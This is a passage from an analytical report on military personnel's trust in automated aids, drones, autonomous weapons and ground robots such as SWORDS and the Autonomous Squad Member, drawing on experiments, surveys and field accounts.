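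This implies that inexperienced soldiers are more likely to follow a machine's bad advice, while confident ones are more likely to reject its good advice. Easy training can make soldiers confident without making them competent. The rote drills that investigators criticised after the Patriot shootdowns could have had that effect, although those crews had learned to trust the machine as well as themselves.

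The evidence on time pressure and workload is weaker. Respondents in the nine-country experiment switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had a shorter time limit, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the increase might be due to haste, poor visibility or tiredness. Time pressure is not necessary for overtrust, since participants in the drone task deferred to the robot in most disagreements even though they could take as long as they liked to decide.

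An operator can still follow a machine he distrusts, since trust, as Lee and See put it, guides reliance but does not completely determine it. People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to their behavior. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* notes that operators give many reasons for not trusting AI, while research shows that people often act as if they trust new software, for example by handing over personal data or using automated vehicles recklessly.

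### Cadets and serving personnel

Two experiments published in 2026 used military participants, who may behave differently from students and online volunteers. The first compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 civilians of similar background, according to Defense One (2026). One aim was to test whether the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust a faulty recommendation. Participants identified a target in a hypothetical military task with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports "some evidence" that the cadets judged the benefits and risks of AI more appropriately than the civilians.

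The cadets' better results are mildly reassuring about the officers the Army is educating, but they come from a survey and can't show how the cadets would act in battle. The cadets may have done better because of their training, because of who applies to West Point, or because they had thought more about military technology.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a second, more realistic study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. It used a detailed replica of an AI system that the military uses to help choose targets. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice. It contrasts this with widespread fears of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The aversion was strongest when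 a strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property.

Some of this reluctance may come from concern for civilians rather than distrust. Under the firing rule, an officer who considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed target should refuse a recommendation he thinks is 80% likely to be right. Experiments could separate this concern from aversion to algorithms by offering officers the same recommendation from a human analyst, because officers who refuse that too are not refusing because of the algorithm.

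Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the personnel's aversion and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. The more thoughtful evaluation matters more, because an explanation is useful to a targeting officer only if it helps him reject wrong recommendations. A rise in overall acceptance does not show that an explanation has this effect. The students at Fort Sill also became less averse when they received an explanation, but to bad aids as well as good ones.

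Armies should be cautious about applying either result to their own crews, because these personnel responded differently from the drone-task participants, who followed a robot that gave random advice. Serving personnel may have more confidence in their own judgement than students trying to remember a tick or a tilde. They also judged a system that resembled one in use. If these differences explain the contrast, the same officer might defer heavily to a machine on an unfamiliar task and resist it on one he has done for years.

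### Danger and guilt

Little of this research shows how fear affects a soldier's reliance on a machine. In a related experiment described by Bryant, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, an enemy or neutral. Before some blocks of trials, the researchers told them to expect a general threat. The warning made the reservists more likely to report enemies, but it did not significantly improve how accurately they spotted real ones. It marginally increased the number of friends and neutrals they mistook for enemies.

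The result shows how expecting danger can affect identification, and suggests that a tense briefing could contribute to fratricide, much as warnings of an attack may have influenced the crew of the *Vincennes*. But the reservists' "arousal" came from reading a paragraph on a screen. The experiment also did not vary an automated aid's advice, so it does not show whether frightened people rely more on a machine.

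Holbrook and colleagues suspect that people under strain may be more likely to see a robot as a capable teammate and trust it. They cite evidence that people have to make a mental effort to avoid treating machines as human. The opposite is also plausible, since a frightened person might trust only his own eyes or a comrade he knows. The researchers acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful, and they recommend that future studies use virtual reality and participants from the military, police or emergency medicine.

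Experiments can show how a machine's advice changes a person's estimate of p, the probability that a target is hostile, in the formula for when to fire. For an operator in combat, the harm M may include his own death, and the harm F the death of someone he knows. In a laboratory, both are numbers or pictures. Virtual reality could raise a participant's heart rate, but he would still know that he was safe. An experiment may therefore predict what a crew will believe about a target, but not how sure it will want to be before firing.

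Decisions also come closer together in experiments than in combat. The drone task presented a new decision every few moments, and its images contained equal numbers of enemies and allies. Patriot crews in 2003 watched their screens for long uneventful periods, and friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. Someone who has seen only friendly aircraft for a week may respond to a sudden alarm differently from a participant in the drone task.

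Guilt is even harder to study than fear because it comes after the decision. An experimenter cannot ethically let a volunteer believe for months that he has killed a friend and then measure how he responds to the next alarm. These experiments therefore cannot show whether, or how quickly, a soldier regains trust after a machine has helped him kill the wrong person. Even in the drone task, which the researchers designed to make people think about dead children, participants did not find out during the simulation which of their missiles had hit civilians.

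## What ground controllers and officers say about drones and autonomous weapons

Surveys can reach people who have faced the danger that experiments leave out, such as the soldiers who direct air strikes close to their own side. The political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 of them and reported in *Why Troops Don't Trust Drones*, a 2017 *Foreign Affairs* article, that the soldiers strongly preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when the enemy was near friendly troops. Drone crews objected that such soldiers had relied heavily on drones in the battle to retake the Syrian city of Raqqa from the Islamic State group (ISIL). In later surveys, cadets, officers and soldiers were more willing to accept weapons that choose their own targets if a person kept some control over them.

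### The controllers' survey

A joint terminal attack controller works with ground troops and tells aircraft by radio what to hit. Joint fires observers pass on information about targets, but only a certified controller may direct the attack. The hardest strikes are "danger close", which the RAF defines as near enough to friendly troops to put them at real risk of injury or death.

Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider presented controllers and observers from all the US services with several combat scenarios and asked whether they would prefer a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft for the strike. They left out pilots, whose careers might depend on one type of aircraft or the other. Armed US drones at the time were Predators or close relatives such as the larger Reaper. Crews at distant bases flew these drones and fired their missiles, and the drones did not choose their own targets.

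In scenarios with high risk to both aircrew and ground troops, 63% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft. When the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% did. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10, a slow attack aircraft built to support ground troops, than ten remotely piloted ones.

The first figure may be lower because the aircrew were in danger and sending a drone would spare the pilot. If so, some controllers were willing to give up their preferred aircraft to protect him, but most were not. The scenarios may have differed in other ways, so the gap of about 27 points does not measure how much weight controllers gave to a pilot's life.

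In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it. Their "trust" is close to what Lee and See call an intention to rely on a machine. A controller could be confident that a drone would hit its target but still not want one overhead. Macdonald and Schneider could not find a level of confidence at which people became willing to use drones, perhaps because few respondents were confident enough.

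### Why a pilot's danger might matter

According to the original article, respondents wanted "pilots with skin in the game". Two veterans had made the same point in a newspaper article that MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014) excerpted. They wrote that they appreciated the work of drone teams, but "we never once prayed that they be brave". If an enemy hits a drone, its operator loses the picture on a monitor, but an A-10 pilot whose plane is hit may die.

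A controller might take a pilot's willingness to share the risk with the troops below as evidence that he cares what happens to them. This is closer to what Wood calls moral trust than to a belief about accuracy. Some respondents pictured drone crews as "coffee-drinking gamers" with no emotional connection to the people on the ground. More accurate missiles would not change that impression, and a fully autonomous aircraft would have no crew to share the risk.

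But danger can also make a pilot less useful. One controller told Macdonald and Schneider that if aircrews are afraid, "they won't come". Drone crews don't have that reason to stay away. Shared risk helps the troops if it makes pilots more committed but not if it makes them more cautious, and the survey did not measure how pilots behaved.

Controllers also judge a pilot by his voice. They described a "warm fuzzy" feeling of comfort and confidence from having a crewed aircraft overhead. Drone pilots also talk to controllers by radio, so hearing a human voice alone cannot explain the preference for crewed aircraft. It may depend more on what the controller imagines about the speaker. A calm voice might sound brave coming from a cockpit overhead but detached coming from an air-conditioned trailer.

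Fear of blame may be another reason controllers prefer manned aircraft. The RAF stresses how much responsibility falls on the controller in a danger-close strike, and in the US forces the ground commander must also give explicit permission. If a bomb falls short, both may have to explain why they chose that aircraft. Choosing a familiar aircraft would be easier to defend, so a controller might ask for an A-10 even if he thought a Reaper would be equally accurate. The survey percentages do not separate this motive from the wish for a pilot who shares the risk.

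### Unfamiliar machines

Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, argued that the respondents distrusted drones because they did not know them well. Howard had directed both crewed and uncrewed aircraft as a controller with US Marines in Iraq. The Marine Corps had no armed drones of its own, so its controllers seldom trained with them, and few controllers outside special operations had worked with them before about 2010. Askonas and Howard expected the distrust to fade with practice. They compared the question about the A-10s to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would prefer one horse or ten horseless carriages.

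They also doubted that respondents had ever faced the scenario in which both the aircrew and the troops were at high risk. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down any fixed-wing aircraft supporting ground troops. The 63% figure therefore probably reflects what controllers imagined they would want.

Askonas and Howard counted one documented friendly-fire strike on US troops by a drone in the two wars, compared with dozens by crewed aircraft. They attributed the difference partly to a drone's ability to watch an area for hours and partly to the extra people who can check a strike from a distance. But at least four groups of people had approved the one mistaken drone strike, so extra reviewers do not always catch an error.

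They acknowledged that the comparison was inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. Suppose there were 25 incidents and drones carried out 8% of strikes, roughly their share of US Air Force strikes in the region in 2015 and 2016. If drones were as dangerous per strike as crewed aircraft, they would cause two of the 25 incidents on average, and one or none about 40% of the time. A single drone incident is therefore too few to show that drones were safer, but it also doesn't suggest that they were more dangerous.

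Askonas and Howard objected on ethical grounds that no one should ask a pilot to risk his life merely to inspire warm feelings in the troops below. Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had never recommended this. They had set out to explain controllers' preferences, not to establish whether those preferences were correct. But their original article urged policymakers to "reexamine their apparent commitment to an unmanned future". If controllers were wrong about drones, that could be a reason to retrain them rather than buy different aircraft.

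*Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepted that the controllers had identified a real fault. A drone's camera gives its pilot a "soda straw" view, sharp but so narrow that he may not know what is happening just outside the frame. A pilot in a cockpit can take in the surroundings faster. CNAS concluded that better drones could solve many of the problems, whereas Macdonald and Schneider had written that "building better drones will not solve this problem". Each could be right about some controllers. A wider view would help a controller who worries that the crew cannot see his troops, but not one who wants the crew to share his danger.

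### Whether experience changed their minds

Macdonald and Schneider tested whether experience affected respondents' preferences. Respondents who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan did not differ significantly from those who had not, and neither did those who had directed armed drones in combat. On average, only 20% of the aircraft that respondents had directed were drones. Those with a higher share were slightly more favourable to drones, but if experience had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 31% of the time (p = 0.308).

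Personal contact with crews seemed more promising. Respondents had met the crew of a crewed aircraft beforehand 12% of the time and had spoken with them by phone 30% of the time. For drone crews, the figures were 6% and 13%. Among respondents with more than average contact with drone pilots, the share who preferred drones and the share with no preference both doubled, but this result was also not statistically significant (p = 0.1146).

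These tests do not settle whether troops learn to trust drones. A nonsignificant result can mean that experience has no effect, or that too few respondents had much experience for an effect to show. People who already liked drones may also have sought out drone crews. Even if contact with crews does increase trust, most troops might still prefer crewed aircraft. In a scenario where only 10% did not prefer a crewed aircraft, doubling that group would leave 80% who did.

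The sampling method makes the p-values harder to interpret. Macdonald and Schneider used snowball sampling, in which respondents suggest other people to survey. This is a practical way to reach a small profession, but people tend to suggest colleagues who think as they do. Standard significance tests assume independent answers, and 450 answers from a few circles of friends contain less information than 450 from strangers.

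### The drone crews' reply

Nine officers, several of them drone pilots, made the sharpest criticism of the survey in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They said it did not match what they had seen in hundreds of strikes with controllers. They cited the campaign against ISIL, most of which took place after the survey. A unit commander had described endless demand for close support from Predators and Reapers as allied fighters retook Raqqa block by block.

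Figures from other battles also suggest that controllers accepted drone strikes at close range. In Sirte, Libya, over 70% of Reaper strikes were danger close, some within 25 metres of friendly forces. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40% of coalition air strikes.

Anderson and colleagues attributed this to the aircraft's weapons. The smallest bombs that fighters usually carried could kill friendly troops or trapped civilians even if they landed exactly on target. The Hellfire has a smaller warhead, and a Reaper can circle slowly while its crew waits for a clear shot. Anderson and colleagues compared the Reaper to a sniper rifle. Controllers would ask for a fighter to destroy a building and a Reaper to hit a gunman in an alley.

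Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use a drone, and by that definition this is good evidence that many controllers did trust them. But a controller who calls in a Reaper because it carries the only safe missile might still prefer to have a pilot overhead. The 90% figure and the Sirte figure can both be right, because the survey measured which kind of aircraft people preferred and the strike records show which kind they used.

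The regional figures are just as ambiguous. Drones flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the area but made only about 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that drones were involved in 50,301 of 61,723 strikes, or 81%, often by finding the target, and had guided other aircraft's weapons more than 1,500 times. A critic could cite the low share of strikes as proof that controllers used drones to watch and fighters to shoot, but a controller who let a drone crew steer a bomb dropped by another aircraft was relying on that crew.

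Anderson and colleagues also argued that if controllers had merely tolerated drones, the drones' share of strikes should have levelled off or fallen as more fighter jets arrived, but it rose. However, the fighting was also moving into cities, where the drones' small missiles were more useful, so the share might have risen even if controllers' feelings had not changed. Allied ground forces also did much of the fighting in Raqqa, and the American who approved a strike may not have been the person closest to the blast. A better test would examine which aircraft controllers requested when their own troops were in danger and a fighter jet and a Reaper were both overhead with suitable weapons.

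The officers objected that fires observers cannot authorise a drone strike. That matters for predicting which aircraft the military will use, but a stray missile can still kill an observer near the target, so his trust is worth studying. Their objection about Marine controllers is stronger. About half of these controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, so the survey did not fully avoid the professional bias that Macdonald and Schneider had tried to exclude. Anderson and colleagues had a similar professional interest, since most of them had made their careers in drones.

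Macdonald and Schneider also admitted that controllers might once have had good reasons to prefer crewed aircraft. Since 2001, Predator crews had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighter crews. Early drones had also suffered from bad radios, limited weapons and poor tactics. If controllers in 2014 were judging drones by those problems, their caution may have been justified rather than prejudiced, and the later demand for drones would show trust following performance, as engineers predict. The survey cannot confirm this because Macdonald and Schneider did not question the same people again after Raqqa.

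Both sides were arguing about trust in people as well as machines. Anderson and colleagues insisted that a controller who speaks to a Reaper pilot is working with another human being using remote equipment. The dispute is therefore limited as evidence about autonomous weapons. Controllers who hesitate over a drone flown by a trained officer might hesitate more over one that flies itself, but respondents never had to consider that choice. The study is also dated as a picture of drone warfare. The Hoover Institution, where Schneider is now a fellow, describes the image of an expensive drone controlled from across the globe as out of date.

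### Cadets and robots that use force

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy in a team with combat robots at each of four levels of independence.

When a human operator controlled every function of the robot, 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. This rose to 6% when the robot, still under human control, could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. Support fell sharply when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a set area, though 51.7% were still at least somewhat willing. The fourth robot could use force independently and fit common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon.

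Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority of cadets would refuse to deploy with the fourth robot, but their figures by service do not quite support this. Some 48.2% of army cadets, 50% of air force cadets and 41.9% of navy cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, or about 47% overall. The majority seems to include cadets who were unsure, as Galliott and Wyatt's figure for army cadets' "discomfort" with the third robot explicitly does. The distinction between unsure and unwilling matters to a commander because training or a good demonstration may persuade an undecided lieutenant more easily than one who has already refused.

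The cadets' most common concern was whether the weapon would hit the right target. Over 86% rated accuracy as an important risk, compared with 83% for safety, 75.5% for the loss of human control and 59.4% for accountability. Among possible benefits, between 83% and 89% considered it important to reduce harm to their own forces, to allies and to civilians, but only 26.5% considered lower costs important. Promoting robots as cheap is therefore unlikely to win over the officers who will work beside them.

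The wording of the questions may have influenced the answers. Galliott and Wyatt note that some cadets hesitated over descriptions that would fit equipment already in service, such as remotely controlled gun turrets. They also cite a 2016 study of the American public, in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than remotely operated ones. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries, covers six uses separately instead of relying on a single question about "military AI". These uses range from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

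### Senior officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on which features of a weapon influence trust. In this kind of experiment, each person rates several imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so a researcher can estimate how much each feature changes the rating. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, gave officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges nine descriptions of such systems in October 2023. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers.

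They rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means neither trust nor distrust, and each step on the original scale equals 0.25.

| Feature of the AI system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

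The officers trusted fully autonomous systems less, but their average score was still slightly on the side of trust. Moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered the score by 0.09, about a third of a step, and the drop was larger when the system carried out strikes. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But more human control did not always increase trust, since officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control.

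Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Raising them from the lowest level (no more than two) to the highest lowered the score by 0.31, more than a full step. But a low score may reflect disapproval of the operation rather than doubt about the machine. An officer could believe a system would work as designed and still refuse to use it because it would kill too many people. One respondent said he would accept civilian deaths only if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

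International regulation increased trust compared with no regulation, as Lushenko emphasises, but trust was almost as high under US regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67). Trust seems to have depended on whether anybody was supervising the technology. Lushenko also presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but respondents read about a US Army technology in a large war, so the results may be better evidence about weapons than about advice to a president.

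In November 2023 Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in US university officer-training programmes. He reports in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. By contrast, the West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* handled a machine's advice better than civilians did. Both results could be true, since a cadet may accept an imperfect weapon in principle but still notice when a particular recommendation is wrong.

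### How confident a machine must be

An officer who accepts an AI system still has to decide how confident it must be before he acts. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked soldiers about this between December 2023 and September 2024. Most of the soldiers were American, and many had just taken part in field exercises. Each of the four questionnaires had between 10 and 140 respondents.

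In one questionnaire, 22 soldiers stated how much confidence an AI would have to report before they acted on its information about a human, a robotic quadruped or a vehicle. They answered for each stage from finding the target to attacking it. The lowest answer was 60%, and the average was between 70% and 80%. In written answers to another questionnaire, soldiers wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some demanded 100% accuracy for friendly forces and civilians.

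Under the firing rule set out earlier, someone who fires at 75% confidence treats a wrong shot as three times as bad as a missed enemy, and someone who insists on certainty could never fire. The lower averages may come partly from including early stages, such as detection, where mistakes are easier to correct. Some soldiers may also have answered about the system's overall accuracy, and others about its confidence in a single target. A soldier's careful threshold won't protect anyone if the system is right only half the time when it shows 80% confidence.

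Ten soldiers answered the question under two sets of rules of engagement. "Weapons tight" means that troops may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. "Weapons free" means they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Soldiers would presumably accept less confidence under weapons free, because commanders usually allow it when few friends are nearby or a missed enemy would be especially dangerous. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not give separate averages for the two conditions, and the sample was too small to establish whether soldiers do accept less. Even if seven of the ten had done so, the share among similar soldiers could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

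Soldiers wrote that, to trust such a weapon, they would want to know its past success and failure rates. Commanders in particular wanted to try it themselves in difficult conditions. Soldiers also valued the experience of other soldiers and tests by outsiders with no stake in the result. Many asked for an emergency stop. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) includes "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me" among the advice it passes on to engineers.

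Respondents also expected to stay near an autonomous weapon and watch it closely. That could prevent an accident, but they would lose some of the time and safety that the machine was supposed to provide.

### Whom the public trusts and blames

Civilians seem to separate two attitudes that Lushenko's single rating combines. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. A system's level of autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought it was. But as autonomy increased, people felt less interpersonal trust, the kind they might feel towards another person, and placed less blame on the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians.

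If officers feel the same way, they may rate fully autonomous systems lower mainly because they dislike having no responsible person to deal with, rather than because they expect more errors. Better test results would not remove that objection. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies asked different questions.

Officers who conduct a military inquiry may be less forgiving than the public when a machine made the decision, so the finding on blame might not make autonomy attractive to an operator. A controller who remembered that the Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director would have little reason to think that a machine's autonomy would protect his career.

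### Answers given in safety

None of these respondents were under fire when they answered. A controller can choose an ideal aircraft on a form, but if his platoon is under attack, he may have to take whatever can arrive in two minutes, even a drone he dislikes. Or he might refuse a system he rated highly a month earlier, because it could now kill a friend. Lushenko acknowledges that his experiment did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

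Strike records capture decisions under fire, but not the reasons for them or the requests that controllers never made. The best evidence would come from asking controllers soon after a mission why they chose one aircraft over another and checking their answers against the radio recordings.

None of these surveys followed the same soldiers through a failure. Macdonald and Schneider call their own results a "snapshot", and the others were also taken at one time. A commander could use them to estimate how much his troops might trust an autonomous weapon going into their first battle with it, but not how much they would still trust it after it had hit one of them.

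## Ground robots in infantry and bomb-disposal units

Soldiers may use the same ground robot for months and see it fail many times, and a survey taken at one moment would miss that experience. The US military had no robots on the ground when it invaded Iraq in 2003. It had 150 there by the end of 2004 and about 12,000 by the end of 2008, according to Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War*. Most were unarmed, remote-controlled vehicles that looked for bombs or scouted ahead. Some troops grew fond of their robots, while others loathed them. The Army sent three armed robots to Iraq in 2007 but kept them behind sandbags because commanders doubted that they were safe to move around.

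### Boomer and the robot in the ditch

A bomb-disposal robot lets a soldier examine a suspected bomb without walking up to it. He steers it by radio while watching pictures from its camera. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a Naval War College paper by a US Army officer, explains why the operator cannot work from far away. Concrete and steel weaken the radio signal, so in a town he has to stay within a few dozen yards. Satellite control from the United States would add a delay of about half a second. In that time a robot moving at a slow walking pace travels 18 inches, far enough to run into a bomb around a corner. The operator is therefore near the danger, and if the robot breaks down, somebody may have to go and get it.

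At Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, American soldiers and Marines held a funeral for a 30-pound robot called Boomer after a roadside bomb destroyed it. They played "Taps", fired a 21-gun salute and awarded it a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. *The Pentagon Wants Human Soldiers to Trust Their Robot Comrades* pairs this story with one from a Marine whose team had a robot that accelerated for no reason and steered erratically. Two or three times a week it drove into a ditch next to a suspected bomb, and the Marines had to call out bomb-disposal specialists. The Marine said it was "all in all a good day" when they drove the robot over a bomb's pressure plate and blew it to pieces.

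Boomer's team was attached to its robot, but caring what happens to a machine is different from trusting it to help. Wood cites a 2009 news report about a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. It could not help him in that fight, so his run shows how much he valued it, or perhaps how hard it was to replace, but not how well he expected it to work. The Marines with the bad robot kept sending it out for some time although they neither liked nor trusted it, presumably because the alternative was to send a person.

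Both attitudes may still depend on how well the robot performs. Soldiers who defended robot funerals online said the machines had saved lives, and in an Army experiment described below, people found a robot less likable if it made mistakes. But these stories from Iraq are anecdotes, and people retell funerals and explosions more often than ordinary working days. Better evidence would come from asking operators how likely their robot is to complete its next task and how much they would risk to recover it, then comparing both answers with the robot's record.

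Attachment can also lead a soldier to hold a robot back from a job it could do and go himself, whereas overtrust leads him to send it to do something it cannot do. Wood worries that such attachment would defeat the purpose of having expendable machines. He suggests that soldiers train with a particular AI program and then load it into replaceable vehicles, so that losing a vehicle does not mean losing the partner. This might not have helped Boomer's team, because Boomer was remote-controlled and any personality its operators saw in it came from its hardware, their own driving and their imagination.

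Designers can encourage such feelings on purpose. The US Air Force's chief scientist proposed giving autonomous systems better "etiquette", such as not interrupting a busy person, and perhaps a more human appearance. According to González, he also warned that human-like features can lead to overtrust. He noted that good manners can improve a team's performance however reliable the system is. But they also make trust harder to calibrate, because a pleasant robot may seem more dependable than it is. In another Air Force experiment, people watched a video of a guard robot using a Taser on someone, and women reported more trust in the robot than men did. They all saw the same behaviour, so at least some of the difference must have come from the viewers.

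### What happened to SWORDS

SWORDS was a remote-controlled robot with a light machine gun. A soldier controlled the gun from a terminal, and the robot did not choose targets. In early 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 to Iraq within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The Army sent only three, in June 2007.

The Army wanted the robots to go round corners or enter buildings before the troops did. Senior leaders thought this unsafe and allowed the robots to serve only as fixed guns. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Magnuson quotes an executive at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, who asked why the Army didn't "just put it on a tripod". The Army's robotics office said an infantry division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty and had not fired their guns in combat.

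More dramatic accounts appeared in April 2008. *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled SWORDS off the battlefield almost immediately because a gun had moved when it should not have. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) went further and described a thwarted rebellion. Both relied on remarks by Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems. He was quoted as saying only that the gun had started moving "when it was not intended to move", and he said that no robot had fired without a command. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) then reported his statement that SWORDS was still deployed. Foster-Miller called the story "an urban legend".

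The legend had some basis in fact, because Foster-Miller admitted that the robots had moved without a command three times, all before they passed a safety certification in 2006. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that overheated on a 45-degree slope and shut itself off, so that the robot slid downhill. Other accounts differ on what moved and when. Fahey told a conference that the turret had moved. Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, written almost a decade after the deployment, reports that a robot's chassis moved during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. None of these accounts documents a gun swinging towards American troops in Iraq. The best-supported version is that the Army deployed the robots to Iraq, kept them there for at least several months and confined them to fixed positions because of earlier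 faults.

"Everybody lost confidence in it," Fahey said of SWORDS, although nobody had been hurt. The Army's Patriot crews, by contrast, kept their authority to fire until they had shot down two friendly aircraft. But Patriot also had successful intercepts, while SWORDS had no combat record, and its developers had rushed it to meet an urgent request without thorough engineering. A commander who refused to let it roam among his soldiers may have been right not to trust it. The doubts on record come from senior officers and officials, and the soldiers at the terminals may have felt differently.

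Keeping the robots still, weighed down with sandbags, made it hard for anyone to regain confidence in them because they accumulated no driving hours. Suppose the Army had wanted to be 95% sure that a robot would move without a command less than once in 1,000 hours. If uncommanded movements happen at random, that would take about 3,000 hours of operation without one. Three robots driving eight hours a day would need 125 days. The Army had approved the purchase of 80 more but never funded them. All 83 together would have needed less than five days.

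Fahey warned that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 or 20 years. No such accident happened, but about a decade later the US military still had no armed ground robots in its inventory, even though a successor to SWORDS had worked as intended at a demonstration in 2010. Magnuson considers SWORDS an early example of a technology abandoned for lack of trust. That is plausible, but the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 also took the Army out of the urban fighting for which it had wanted the robots.

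### The Autonomous Squad Member

After SWORDS, US Army psychologists studied whether soldiers would trust a robot more if it gave them more information about itself. They used the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot designed to accompany an infantry squad. Their model of transparency covered a robot's goals and intentions, its reasoning, its constraints and the outcomes it predicted. In early studies they tried several ways of displaying this information and developed icons that a soldier could read at a glance. González reports that people trusted the robot more when it gave them more of this information.

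Most research of this kind had used machines that never made mistakes. In the project's third and last study, Julia Wright and her colleagues added errors. Participants monitored simulated squads of soldiers and a robot as they moved along a training course, and evaluated the robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but the robot sometimes misread an event and did the wrong thing.

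The robot always displayed what it was doing, why, and what it expected to happen. In some trials it also displayed the logic behind its decision. In a hypothetical case, the basic display might show that the robot was stopping to avoid a threat, and the fuller display would add how it had weighed the threat against the delay.

According to the Army Research Laboratory, the robot's reliability decided how far people trusted it and how reliable they expected it to be, however much of its reasoning it displayed. After an error, participants rated the robot as less reliable even if it made no more mistakes. These ratings slowly recovered, but for the rest of the experiment, participants who had seen an error were less confident in their assessments of the robot than those who had not.

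This lasting uncertainty may be rational. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a robot watches it handle 20 events correctly. A standard estimate (Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure) puts its reliability at 21 out of 22, or about 95%, with a margin of about 4 percentage points. If the robot gets one of the 20 wrong, the estimate falls to 91% and the margin grows to 6 points. A single error should therefore lower an observer's estimate of the robot's reliability and make him less certain of that estimate.

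More transparency did increase trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, possibly because a soldier can compare the robot's account of what it has seen with his own view before anyone acts on it. Wright suggested that detailed information may offset some effects of unreliability in particular tasks, and wanted to find out which tasks.

Adding the underlying logic to the explanation did not cancel the effect of an error, but every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment did not test how people react to an unexplained error. Participants also rated the robot from outside the team, without having to decide whether to follow it through a doorway.

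### Live fire

The Army came closer to combat conditions at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, when crews in a manned vehicle worked with armed unmanned vehicles in live-fire gunnery and other exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that the teams often achieved qualifying scores, but trust across the crews was only low to moderate. Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology, even after substantial training.

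If a crew does much of the work by hand, a good score partly reflects the crew's skill and is weak evidence of how well the automation would have done alone. The scores therefore don't prove that the soldiers trusted the system too little. Brewer and colleagues suggest that soldiers held back because the technology was immature and completely new to them. If so, their caution may have matched what the system could do. Repeating the gunnery with the automated functions on throughout would show whether the soldiers were right.

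The crews' radio talk may offer another way to study trust. Higher-performing crews spoke more formally and used more words about seeing and hearing. Perhaps crews that keep telling each other what they can see are better at catching a machine's mistakes, but good crews may also talk this way without it helping them do so.

In later Army trials, prototypes often failed before anyone could properly measure soldiers' trust in them. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe work with 114 soldiers at six events. At a live-fire event, soldiers dropped training rounds from three small drones until all three had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it aligned its sights and finished a round of practice.

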